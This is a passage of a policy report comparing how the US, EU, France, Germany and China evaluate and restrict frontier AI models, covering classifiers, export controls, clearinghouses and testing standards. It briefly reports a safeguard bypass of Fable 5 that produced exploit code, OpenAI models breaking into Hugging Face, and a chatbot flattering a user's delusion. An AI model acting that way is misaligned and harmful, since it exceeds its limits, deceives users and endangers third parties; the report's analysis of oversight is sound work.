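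The NNSA gave Anthropic a list of signs that distinguish weapons work from ordinary discussion of nuclear power, medicine or policy. Anthropic used the list to build a classifier, a program that sorts conversations into worrying and harmless ones.

In August 2025 Anthropic reported that, in preliminary tests on synthetic prompts, the filter caught 94.8% of questions about nuclear weapons and raised no false alarms. It gave the overall accuracy as 96%. If these figures come from the same test, the filter's only errors were the 5.2% of weapons questions that it missed, so:

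5.2% × share of prompts about weapons = 4%

That makes the share about 77%. In real use, almost nobody asks Claude how to build a nuclear weapon, so false alarms matter much more. Suppose that 10 million conversations include 100 about building a weapon, and that the filter wrongly flags one harmless conversation in 1,000. It would catch about 95 of the 100 but also flag about 10,000 harmless ones, so fewer than one flag in 100 would be correct. A small test can't rule out that rate of false alarms, because even after 100 harmless prompts without one, the true rate could be as high as about 3%.

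Once Anthropic used the filter on real conversations, it saw false alarms when events in the Middle East led more people to discuss nuclear weapons. It handled these by reviewing flagged conversations together, which gave more context than reviewing each one alone.

The arrangement served both aims. The NNSA kept its most sensitive knowledge secret, and the public got some protection from anyone trying to use Claude to build a weapon. But outsiders can't check whether the list of signs is good, and a patient attacker could learn something about it by trying different questions. The filter also works only where a developer runs the model and keeps the filter on, so it would not prevent an open-weight model from sharing dangerous nuclear knowledge.

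## Acting on a result

A worrying test result can lead to six main responses, and officials often combine them.

| Response | Effect on national security | Effect on public safety |
|---|---|---|
| Fix the model or its filters | Hostile states get less from the public service, though a stolen copy is as dangerous as before | Ordinary criminals get less help |
| Delay the release | Agencies gain time to prepare, and perhaps to use the model first | Software makers gain time to mend flaws, but honest users wait |
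| Limit who can use it | Adversaries find it harder to get the model | The chosen users can protect their customers, while other defenders go without |
| Repair vulnerable software | State networks become safer, but spies lose some ways into foreign ones | Everyone who installs the repair is safer |
| Bar government purchase | A risky product stays off official networks | People who rely on public services are safer, but other users stay exposed |
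| Warn the public | Adversaries hear the warning too | Users and small organisations can protect themselves |

Delays and limits mostly buy time for repairs, since they stop working once anyone can download an equally capable model.

### Trusted partners and the clearinghouse

Under Executive Order 14409, the government and the developer of a covered frontier model choose its trusted partners together, but the government has published no criteria for the choice. The Federation of American Scientists wants NIST to write criteria based on what an organisation does. The law firm Ropes & Gray warned that the arrangement could give some companies preferential early access to the best models. A bank chosen as a partner could strengthen its systems months before a rival, and a hospital that was not chosen would have no published rule to cite in contesting the decision.

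The order also gave the Treasury 30 days to form a clearinghouse for software flaws. The White House launched it on 14 July, 12 days late, under the name Gold Eagle. According to SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026), it gathers findings from government and industry, ranks them and coordinates repairs, but does not order companies to fix anything. At the launch, officials had not said which agency would run it from day to day or how it would protect its data. Data protection matters because a list of unrepaired flaws would be very valuable to a thief. The Treasury had not specifically requested money for the clearinghouse in its 2027 budget, according to the Congressional Research Service.

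Experts quoted in Geller's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026) called the government's promises overblown but thought the clearinghouse could help organisations decide what to patch first. That would be useful because AI now finds flaws faster than people can fix them. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes the company's own early-access programme for Mythos Preview. By 22 May, Anthropic had reported an estimated 530 serious flaws to the maintainers of open-source software, who had patched 75 of them, or 14%. The count was early and probably missed some fixes, but several maintainers said they were overloaded, and some asked Anthropic to slow down. Businesses fixing their own code moved faster, patching over 2,100 flaws in three weeks with a weaker public model. Volunteer maintainers therefore need programmers and money from a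 clearinghouse more than further reports.

### How much time defenders get

The order allows the government up to 30 days of access to a model before trusted partners get it, but doesn't set how long the partners' access lasts. Open-weight models have recently matched closed models four to seven months after the closed models' release. If partners had a model for 60 days before its public release, and an open-weight equivalent followed 120 days after that release, partners would get the model 180 days before the equivalent appeared.

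| Day | Event | Days until the open-weight equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Government gets access | 210 |
| 30 | Trusted partners get access | 180 |
| 90 | Public release | 120 |
| 210 | Anyone can download an equivalent | 0 |

A software supplier that is not a partner starts on day 90. If it takes the usual 90 days to fix a flaw, a hospital that uses the software has 30 days left to install the fix.

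The example assumes that delaying the release of a closed model also delays its open-weight equivalent. That may be partly true, because developers can train a model on the answers of a rival's public model (distillation). But if open-weight developers advance at their own pace, each extra day given to partners takes a day from everyone else. A long partner period is then worthwhile only if the partners' repairs also protect outsiders.

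### Who is protected first

The order sets the same 30-day deadline for national security systems, military networks, civilian agencies and local services, but the required actions differ. Officials must "prioritize the cyber defense" of federal systems. For states, rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities, CISA must "facilitate access" to tools, including covered frontier models "where appropriate".

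CISA is poorly placed to deliver even that. The White House has proposed cutting CISA's budget by a further $700 million, according to the Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026). In October, President Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate the government's dealings with critical infrastructure and AI companies. Geller (2026) writes in *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* that CISA was "nowhere to be seen" in it.

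Federal agencies also had difficulty adopting Mythos. In June, Kelley and DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Lack of White House guidance has complicated agency Mythos adoption* that agencies' technology leaders had no clear direction on how to get the model or use it.

Large software makers were among the first to benefit. Anthropic chose about 50 initial partners in April, and operators in power, water, healthcare and telecommunications joined only in June, according to Cybersecurity Dive. This order is defensible because a software maker's fixes can protect all its users. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview, and every hospital that updates Firefox benefits. A small hospital with its own access to Mythos might have nobody able to use it. But some hospitals can't install the fixes, perhaps because they depend on old equipment. Help with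 installation would benefit them more than early access to a model.

### Disclosing a software flaw or keeping it

An intelligence agency that keeps a software flaw secret and uses it to spy may uncover a terrorist plot or a hostile government's plans. But keeping the flaw secret leaves everyone who runs the software vulnerable to anyone else who finds it.

The US government decides whether to disclose a flaw through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, whose charter the White House published in November 2017. It works in these steps:

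1. An agency that learns of a flaw unknown to the public reports it to a secretariat, which the NSA runs, and recommends disclosing or keeping it.
2. Other agencies with an interest have five working days to agree or object.
3. If they can't settle a disagreement, an interagency review board decides, by majority vote if necessary.
4. The government tells the maker, or keeps the flaw and reconsiders the decision within a year.

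The board weighs a flaw's value to spies, soldiers and police against the number of people who use the software and the damage an attacker could do. Its members include the intelligence agencies and the departments of the Treasury, Commerce, Energy and Homeland Security. The health department has no permanent seat but can take part when a flaw concerns it. The government disclosed 39 flaws in the 2023 fiscal year, according to an unclassified report by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which did not give the number kept secret.

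Better AI weakens the case for keeping flaws secret because it makes outsiders more likely to find them. If outsiders have a 5% chance each month of finding a particular flaw, it has a 54% chance of staying secret for a year. If cheap models raise the monthly chance to 20%, the chance of it staying secret for a year falls to 7%, and a yearly review is too slow.

Gold Eagle raises a further problem because an agency could exploit a flaw that a company reports before the company repairs it, though it couldn't keep the flaw for long. The order directs the clearinghouse to coordinate repairs and does not mention the review board. Barring agencies from exploiting anything reported to the clearinghouse would give companies more reason to take part.

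### The dispute over Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic wanted to give about 70 more organisations access to Mythos Preview, which roughly 50 could already use. On 29 April an administration official said the White House opposed the plan, according to Lowenkron and Anderson in *Anthropic plan to expand Mythos access opposed by White House*.

Officials worried about misuse, and there was evidence for this concern because a small group in a private online forum had gained access to the model on the day Anthropic announced it. They also worried that Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve more customers without slowing the government's own use. The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits as it blocks wider access* noted that the NSA was already using the model. An Anthropic spokesperson replied in Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026) that "compute is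 not a constraint". Neither side published figures that would settle the question of computing power.

Addressing the first worry serves both aims, since a leaked model could help both spies and thieves. Addressing the second mainly serves national security, because it puts the state's use of the model ahead of other defenders' use.

The delay lasted almost five weeks. On 2 June, the day Trump signed the order, Anthropic announced in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that it was adding about 150 organisations, twice as many as it had planned in April. It said it had worked with the US government for several weeks beforehand. The delay may have produced better security checks, but neither side has shown that it did.

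How much defenders lost because of it is also uncertain. The first partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in about a month, an average of 200 each. At that rate, 70 more partners would have found another 14,000 in a month. That estimate is probably far too high, because the first partners included makers of some of the world's most widely used software. Some of the extra flaws would also have had to wait to be fixed.

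### The June order on Fable 5

Anthropic released two versions of one model on 9 June. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to selected partners for defensive work.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 June | The Commerce Department requires a licence for foreigners' access, and Anthropic disables both models for everyone |
| 26 June | Commerce lets "certain trusted partners" use Mythos 5 again |
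| 30 June | Commerce lifts the controls |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns to the public |

The letter barred foreign nationals wherever they were, including those living in the United States and those working for Anthropic, but exempted lawful permanent residents. Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026).

Researchers at Amazon had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said that the government had given it only verbal evidence. The company later tested weaker models on the same material. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several found the same flaws and that every model tested, including Kimi K2.7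 from the Chinese company Moonshot, could write the same exploit. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but the claim is specific enough for others to check.

Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary in charge of export controls, gave the government's account to a House committee in July. S&P Global (2026) quotes him as saying that the order rested on "our evaluation of the risks", and that CAISI was the part of the department that assessed models. He also said that other agencies had not reviewed the order and did not need to. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested both the original and the improved safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If so, CAISI's findings are hard to reconcile with an emergency ban, unless it ran the tests afterwards or officials had a concern they have not disclosed.

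The letter relied on two legal provisions, described in Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One lets the department place interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. The other lets it tell a company it needs a licence when goods might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Commerce often sends private letters of this kind about chip sales to particular Chinese buyers, but a ban on every foreigner was unprecedented, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*.

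The harder legal question is whether using a model counts as exporting it. In 2009, 2011 and 2014, the Commerce Department advised companies that remote use of software was not an export if no code or technology was transferred. A Fable user sees the model's answers but not its weights. Commerce could reply that a rival with enough answers can extract a model's abilities through distillation. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this argument doubtful, because the rules don't treat showing a foreigner a finished program as an export, even though an engineer can laboriously reconstruct the source code from it. Lawfare thought the order had at least a plausible legal framework.

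On 18 June, four House members, two from each party, wrote to ask for the legal and factual basis for the controls. Rep. Liccardo's office published the letter as *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). A customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, a week before Commerce lifted the controls.

**What it achieved.** Anthropic built a filter that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. It also promised the government earlier access to models and their safeguards, faster reports of jailbreaks, and computing power for research. Kessler told the committee that other developers now know the department has "tools at our disposal" if they avoid the voluntary process. These are gains for officials who want influence over releases. If Anthropic's tests are right, the direct gain in security was small, because an attacker could get the same help from models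 that stayed online.

A ban by nationality suits the national security aim much better than the public safety aim. Under the letter's terms, an American criminal could have kept using the bypass, while Anthropic's foreign engineers could not have worked with the model to repair it. Only the complete shutdown, which the letter did not require, stopped both groups.

More than 120 security and technology professionals asked the government to lift the order within two days, according to PYMNTS's *Cybersecurity Experts Ask Feds to Lift Restrictions on Mythos*. *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026) reported that some early testers, including Cisco and the industrial security firm Dragos, kept access to the older Mythos Preview, but the European Union's cybersecurity agency lost it. More than 100 organisations regained access to Mythos 5 on 26 June,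 four days before the controls ended for everyone else (The Business Times, *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos AI to 'trusted' US organizations*, 2026).

The shutdown lasted 18 days. Defenders lost between a tenth and an eighth of their head start, which ended in November when Moonshot published the weights of a model with similar hacking ability. Ordinary businesses had to find every tool that called Fable 5 and switch it to another model. After Fable 5 returned, the new filter blocked harmless coding requests more often.

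A graded response would have been less disruptive. Anthropic has proposed scoring a jailbreak by how much ability it adds, how many kinds of attack it enables, how easy it is to use, and how easy it is to find. By Anthropic's account, the Amazon technique would score low on the first two, which would justify a quick repair rather than a recall. The government would need to score jailbreaks itself, because a developer has a reason to score its own failures leniently.

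### The state as a customer

Governments can also respond to a result by refusing to buy a product. CAISI's agreement to support evaluation in federal procurement could bring test results into those decisions. The right test depends on how the model will be used. To protect the public, an office that uses a model to summarise benefit claims needs to know how often the model gets a claim wrong. A ministry that handles secrets needs to know whether attackers can hijack the model or whether its maker has hidden a back door.

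The Pentagon's break with Anthropic started from a dispute over restrictions on use, not from a test score. The company wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, and the government refused any restrictions. In February 2026 Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models, and the Pentagon named the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic was the first American company to receive that label, according to the think tank R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco*.

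The Pentagon argues that a supplier that can change or restrict a model might interfere with a military operation, and that elected governments, rather than companies, should decide how the armed forces use lawful tools. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, told Congress that Anthropic's chief executive "shouldn't have a sole decision-making over what we do". Anthropic argues that the designation punished it for its views. The Pentagon could also have bought from other developers without labelling Anthropic a risk, and it did sign new deals with several. The best reply is that, without the label, Claude could still reach military systems through other contractors.

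Courts have disagreed about the designations. In August a federal court in California found that one was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation made under a different law. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, reports that the majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the ruling still stood in mid-November.

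Meanwhile the rest of the government kept buying. By mid-April officials were negotiating for Mythos Preview, and by the end of the month the White House was drafting guidance to let agencies work around the designation, as Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported. In October Anthropic announced a wider agreement, including a 40% discount, with the General Services Administration, which buys for federal agencies. The two policies do not strictly contradict each other, because an office can tolerate a supplier's control more easily than a combat unit can, but they make it hard to believe that officials regard Claude as dangerous in itself. Testers could help with part of the dispute by checking whether a fixed copy of the model, running on government computers, would keep working without further action by Anthropic.

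### The September accord

Trump and leading AI companies took a more cooperative approach on 29 September, when they signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. The White House set deadlines for it in December. Six companies, including Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX, agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December and are to form internal safety teams by the same date, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

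The companies will therefore hire auditors a month before the deadline for the standards those auditors may need to apply. A gap this short matters little if the standards arrive on time and the contracts allow for them. Auditors could then check whether a company that received a bad test result changed the model, delayed it or limited who could use it, which neither CAISI nor the NSA reports publicly. For public safety, the standards should also cover harm to users and actions that a model takes without permission, since a company could defend itself well against spies and still release a product that endangers its customers.

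## The European Union, France and Germany

American officials restricted Fable 5 with export controls, a national security tool. The European Union deals with the same models mainly through product law. Article 1 of its AI Act lists the law's aims as a working internal market, wider use of trustworthy AI, and strong protection of health, safety and fundamental rights. It leaves out national security because member states have kept that responsibility for themselves. But a law covering the most capable models has to address weapons and hacking, so the EU AI Office has to study some of the same model abilities that the NSA studies.

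### What the Act excludes and covers

Article 2(3) of the AI Act leaves member states' powers over national security untouched. Its current wording, given in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), also exempts AI systems whose makers or users intend them "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". A chatbot on public sale stays within the Act even if a defence ministry buys it, but a targeting system that a contractor builds from the same model for the army alone is exempt. The Act gives no EU body the job of checking whether that targeting system is reliable.

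Article 3(65) defines a "systemic risk" by three conditions:

- The risk is specific to capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models.
- It has a significant impact on the EU market, because of the models' reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to "public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights, or the society as a whole".
- It can spread at scale through the products that other firms build on the models.

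The term "public security" extends the definition to biological weapons and cyberattacks, but the definition mostly serves the public safety aim, since it covers harm from any cause and does not mention a state's position against its rivals. In *Germany Establishes an AI Safety and Security Institute*, Pralle, Frei and colleagues (2026) point out that the definition concerns the Union market rather than the exposure of any single member state. They also want national testers to test specialised models outside the Act's category, such as a genome model that could help someone design a pathogen.

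### The Code of Practice and its four risks

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the Act. Its safety chapter lists four systemic risks that signatories must always assess. The table shows these risks alongside the British and American mandates.

| Risk | EU Code of Practice | UK AISI | CAISSI |
|---|---|---|---|
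| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Named | Covers chemical and biological risks | Names biosecurity and chemical weapons |
| Cyberattacks | Named | Named | Named |
| Loss of control over a model | Named | Named, under autonomous systems | Not in the mandate's examples |
| Harmful manipulation | Named | Named, as AI's influence on people | Only influence from adversaries' systems |
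| Fraud and child sexual abuse | Not among the four | Named | Not named |
| Discrimination and other fundamental rights | Not among the four, but signatories must consider such risks | Left to other bodies | Not named |
| Rivals' progress and hidden back doors | Not among the four | Not named | Named |

The European list is closer to the British list than to the American one. The European and British lists both include manipulation, which the American list does not. The inclusion of fundamental rights is more distinctive to the European list, although developers have more freedom to decide that a rights risk is not systemic than to skip a test for cyberattacks.

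The Code's four risks do not clearly cover the kind of threat that matters most to a state watching its rivals, such as a foreign model with a back door for spying on one ministry. CAISI's mandate does cover such a model. The Code also leaves out ordinary fraud. The EU deals with AI-generated child sexual abuse material through a ban in the Act itself.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed the Code, but Meta has not (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). Meta still has to obey the AI Act.

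### How the AI Office can test a model

Since its enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026, the AI Office has been able to take a case through these steps:

1. The office discusses the developer's risk assessment with it. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* calls these dialogues a "first tool of choice", and formal powers are for cases where they are not enough.
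2. Under Article 91, the Commission requests documents and information.
3. Under Article 92, the office evaluates the model, after consulting a board of member states. It may do so because the documents don't settle whether the developer complies, or in order to investigate a systemic risk.
4. Under Article 93, the Commission can request safeguards, or require the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.
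5. Under Article 101, it can impose a fine, after giving the developer at least 21 days to answer its preliminary findings.

Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), the European Commission can demand the weights and source code of a model it is evaluating, along with every level of access that the developer's own employees have. It can also make the developer switch off logging, which should stop the company from collecting the test questions and training later models on them. American and British testers have to negotiate for all of this.

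These rules partly solve the problem of a developer that hands over a model but gives no help with it. They forbid the developer from imposing constraints that materially impede the test. But the regulation's article on access does not require the company's engineers to show testers which tools and prompts get the best performance from the model.

The Commission can appoint outside experts. When it judges their independence, it must consider any contracts they have had with AI developers over at least the previous 12 months. Private evaluators often gain their experience by working for developers, so a strict reading of this rule would exclude some of the most skilled.

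In an emergency, the Commission can keep a model off the market before it opens proceedings. It must have initial evidence that the developer has broken the Act, and there must be an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act covers. The American order on Fable 5 did not depend on Anthropic having broken any rule. The EU's requirement for evidence of a breach protects companies from arbitrary orders, but it could slow the response to a dangerous model whose developer had complied with the Act.

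### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that took effect in July 2026, delayed the Act's duties for high-risk systems. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, written while negotiations continued, explained that this delay did not directly affect the powers in Articles 91 to 93. The final text keeps those powers.

The Omnibus did extend the AI Office's authority over finished products. If one company makes both a model and a system based on it, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT, the office is now, with some exceptions, the only body that supervises the system under the AI Act. It can inspect premises, order access and impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover. For a company with €20 billion in yearly turnover, that is up to about €2.7 million a day.

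This matters for users like the man whose chatbot kept agreeing with his delusion. Article 5 bans systems that exploit a person's vulnerability due to age, disability, or social or economic situation, if the system materially distorts the person's behaviour and is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. The office could investigate a chatbot under this ban. Flattery alone might not meet the test, because investigators would have to show that the chatbot exploited a vulnerability, not just that it gave a poor answer.

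The exceptions leave some of the uses closest to state security with national authorities, including systems for critical infrastructure and those provided by police and border agencies.

### Confidentiality

Article 78 requires officials to protect trade secrets, classified information, and public and national security interests. They may request only data they strictly need, and must delete it when they no longer need it. Article 92 does not require the office to publish its evaluations. The office must publish its decisions on finished systems, including the companies' names and any penalties, but a test of a model that ended in a private promise to improve might never become public.

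The Commission can share confidential information with "regulatory authorities" in other countries if the two sides have agreed on confidentiality. Read literally, this would not cover UK AISI, which is not a regulator. The Act also allows information from investigations of finished systems to be used only for enforcing the Act, which should prevent an intelligence agency from using it to plan an attack.

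### What the office has done so far

The AI Office's public record on testing is mostly preparation. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* reports on the office's workshop about qualifications for outside testers. The office has also asked experts for advice on "embedded evaluations" of models with systemic risk, in the Commission's *Call for participants*. Neither document gives test results, and the office's dialogues with developers are private, so outsiders have little to judge.

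In July the office had 145 staff, according to Soares, with 38 in its AI safety team and 34 in regulation and compliance. The Commission wants 38 more, subject to the 2027 budget. Even if all of them joined those two teams, the teams would have 110 people. Pour Demain, a think tank cited by Lawfare, recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030 and judged the office's projected staff and budget inadequate. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a group that works on AI risk, advised the office to concentrate on the few developers with the most capable models, possibly starting with cyber risks.

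Martino Lena argues in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (2026) that developers still decide for themselves what counts as safe and when to stop testing, and don't have to disclose that these are choices. She proposes a public classification of such choices. Hungary has proposed putting EU safety teams inside the laboratories, which would let officials watch developers make them.

Incidents at AI laboratories became the first test of enforcement, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). In one, OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July, according to Soares. Such cases are legally awkward because Article 2(8) excludes research and testing before a model goes on the market. But that exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and according to the European Commission, developers of a model that will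 be among the most capable must report it while they are still building it. A company could argue that the incident was a closed exercise that went wrong, and the Commission could reply that an attack on a real company is no longer laboratory research.

### Late access to Mythos 5

ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, got access to Mythos 5 three months after Anthropic's selected partners did, according to Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026). BDM's *Après cinq mois de négociations, l’UE accède enfin à Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that the negotiations lasted five months and that ENISA was also testing GPT-6 Astra. The American export controls explain part of the wait, but the Commerce Department had lifted them by 30 June.

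It is unclear whether the EU's legal powers helped ENISA get access. The news came on 10 September, 39 days after the Commission gained the power to fine developers, and Gouin-Peyrot (2026), in *L'agence de cybersécurité européenne teste les "dangereux" Claude Mythos 5*, mentions regulatory pressure. But the talks had begun in about April, and the power to demand a model belongs to the Commission, not ENISA. Anthropic had also released Mythos 5 only to a limited group, so it could have argued that the model was not on the EU market.

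The British experience suggests that other things mattered more than legal powers. UK AISI can't compel anyone, but it had evaluated Anthropic's earlier Mythos Preview in April, according to ARY News' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026). An established team that a developer trusts may get a restricted model sooner than a regulator with a right to demand it. A European fine also could not free an American company from an American order to deny foreigners access. Legal powers would be more useful against a developer that sold a model widely in Europe and refused to let it be tested.

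### France and Germany

France set up its National Institute for AI Evaluation and Security (INESIA) in early 2025. The General Secretariat for Defence and National Security, which works for the prime minister, steers it together with the economy ministry's enterprise directorate. The institute is a network of existing bodies, including the national cybersecurity agency, the computer science institute Inria and the national testing laboratory. It has no power to fine developers.

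The same secretariat houses Viginum, which monitors foreign interference online, and the French government wants to strengthen its capacity to evaluate AI's role in manipulating information. The European Code treats manipulation as a general risk to society, while France thus treats it partly as a threat from hostile states. A French tester could reasonably examine whether a model helps a foreign propaganda campaign and give less attention to whether it manipulates a lonely customer into paying for more conversations.

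The AI model Mythos prompted Germany's interest in evaluating AI for national security. *What Germany's AI Security Institute Could Learn From Other Countries* (Wählisch, 2026) says that a public debate about attacks on the country's financial system drew attention to the plan for an institute. Newswav's *Germany to set up national AI safety institute* reported that the government at first had no access to the model. On 8 June 2026, the National Security Council decided to create an AI Safety and Security Institute, the DE-AISI.

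The institute began in Berlin with people and skills from the Federal Office for Information Security (BSI), which covers security, and the Federal Network Agency (BNetzA), which covers safety. Pralle and colleagues report that the council's decision seems to be mainly about cyber risks, but the digital ministry plans a broader remit in a second phase. Most funding proposals range from €60 million to at least €75 million a year, compared with £66 million for the British institute. German rules normally prevent federally funded bodies from paying staff more than comparable federal employees earn, so Pralle and colleagues suggest making the institute a state-owned company with an exemption.

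The industry association Bitkom wants the institute to focus on new risks to Germany's security and sovereignty, because other bodies already deal with consumer protection, data protection and AI ethics. British ministers made a similar argument about bias. The argument is somewhat stronger in Germany, where the AI Act gives other authorities real powers, but it doesn't show that any of them tests frontier models for these harms.

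In June, the British and German governments issued the *UK-Germany joint statement on advanced AI safety and security*, published by the German-British Chamber of Industry & Commerce. It commits them to share good practice in evaluation, align research priorities and exchange expertise, but not to share models or the results of particular tests. Germany's digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, added that the cooperation reflects the AI Office's powers under EU law. France and Germany announced their own partnership on 17 July, also meant to complement EU arrangements, according to MLex's *Franco-German AI security and development partnership announced* (2026).

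### Duplication, and findings that may not reach Brussels

The AI Office, ENISA and the French and German institutes all have reason to test the hacking ability of the same few American models. Some repetition is useful because a second team can catch the first one's mistakes, but each body needs scarce specialists and has to arrange its own access to the models. In CERTAIN's *Does Germany need its own AI Safety Institute?*, Kevin Baum, who helped draft an early plan for a German institute, warned against simply building another centre and adding to fragmentation.

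A bigger problem is that the bodies with secret knowledge and the body with legal powers may not share their findings with each other. The DE-AISI can't order a developer to fix a model, but one of its parent agencies, the BNetzA, enforces the AI Act in Germany and can ask the Commission to use its powers. Pralle and colleagues therefore think developers may withhold confidential information from the institute. They suggest the institute could share only general findings with its parent agencies, and nothing about a particular developer.

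That would protect the institute's access but would reduce public safety. German testers could find a serious flaw in a company's model and tell only the company, so the AI Office, which could demand a fix, would not know about it. The institute could instead promise developers a set period to fix a flaw before it informs the AI Office. The Act already provides a suitable channel, since an independent scientific panel can formally alert the office to a dangerous model, and the office can then evaluate it.

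## China, Japan, Singapore and joint international tests

A company must satisfy the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) before it can offer a chatbot to the public in China. The CAC assesses political content, public order, users' rights and some technical security together, so safety alone isn't enough to pass. In the EU, officials can investigate a model, but a developer doesn't need their approval to launch it.

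### The assessment before launch

A pseudonymous writer, Bit Wise, in *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, pieced together how the assessment works from official documents and interviews with Chinese lawyers in 2024:

1. The company registers its algorithm, which is largely a formality.
2. If the product is for the public, the company also files the model itself. It submits a report on its own safety tests, its test questions and its list of blocked keywords.
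3. It creates accounts so that provincial officials, or possibly contractors, can question the model.
4. If officials are dissatisfied with the answers, the company adjusts the model and they test it again.

Scholars disagree about whether this is a registration or a licence. The rules require only a filing, but officials can keep a product off the market by withholding acceptance until they are satisfied. In practice, that is much closer to a licence than the voluntary review in Trump's order is.

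Euronews (2024) reported that officials ask about political topics and President Xi Jinping, among other things. Popular Chinese chatbots decline questions about the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests. Companies don't always learn what they got wrong. An employee of a Hangzhou firm, quoted in Language Log's *Government dampers on AI in the PRC, part 2*, said that the firm failed the first time for unclear reasons and asked its peers for advice. It passed the second time, after "a bit of guessing and adjusting", in a process that took months.

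The government publishes only successful filings, so outsiders can't tell how many fail or how strict the assessment is. Bit Wise counted 190 successful filings by August 2024, and *Benchmarking LLM Compliance with China's AI-Generated Content Regulations* (Cui, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports 663 by December 2025.

### The national standard

The technical requirements are in the Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a national standard that took effect on 1 November 2025. Its drafters included Baidu, Alibaba, DeepSeek and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security. They translated the Chinese word *ānquán* as "security" in their English title, while the American translators chose "safety".

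The standard lists 31 risks in five groups. A company must write at least 2,000 test questions, with a minimum number for each risk.

| Group | Risks | Examples | Minimum questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations of "socialist core values" | 8 | Inciting subversion or separatism, harming the national image, promoting terrorism or pornography | 400 |
| Discrimination | 9 | Ethnicity, gender, age, health | 450 |
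| Commercial violations | 5 | Copyright, trade secrets | 100 |
| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | Harm to physical or mental health, privacy, defamation | 140 |
| Unreliable answers in sensitive services | 2 | Wrong or useless answers in medicine, counselling or finance | 40 |

Most of the last four groups serve the public safety aim. The first group mixes public safety and national security aims with political control. A rule against promoting terrorism protects people and the state, but a rule against harming the national image can restrict a citizen who has no link to any adversary.

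The model then has to pass three tests:

- **Content.** People mark the answers to at least 1,000 randomly chosen questions, and software marks at least 1,000. In each check, at least 90% of the answers must be free of all 31 risks.
- **Questions to refuse.** From a separate bank of at least 500, testers pick at least 300. The model must refuse at least 95% of them.
- **Questions to answer.** A third bank, also of at least 500, covers subjects such as China's political system, history and ethnic groups. The model may refuse no more than 5% of a sample of at least 300.

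Because of the third test, a company can't pass by blocking every political subject. The chatbot has to discuss some of them, and the content test checks whether its answers are acceptable.

Because the content test has one pass mark for all 31 risks, a model can pass while doing very badly on one of them. A bank of 2,000 questions needs only 20 about endangering someone's physical or mental health, so a chatbot that answered all 20 dangerously would lose about one percentage point. The separate bank of questions that a model should refuse doesn't have to cover the subject. A chatbot that agreed with every deluded user could therefore pass. Separate pass marks for the most serious risks would fix this.

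The standard also requires companies to check their models for back doors, audit their code and watch for attacks hidden in users' messages. But none of the 31 risks concerns how well a model can hack, how much it would help someone make a weapon, or whether an agent exceeds its instructions.

### A pass and a fail

Cui and colleagues, all at Tongji University in Shanghai, tested 20 models on 2,303 questions and graded the answers against the standard's 2024 predecessor. Z.ai's GLM-4.7 gave acceptable answers 91.6% of the time, compared with 86.4% for DeepSeek-7B, an older and smaller model.

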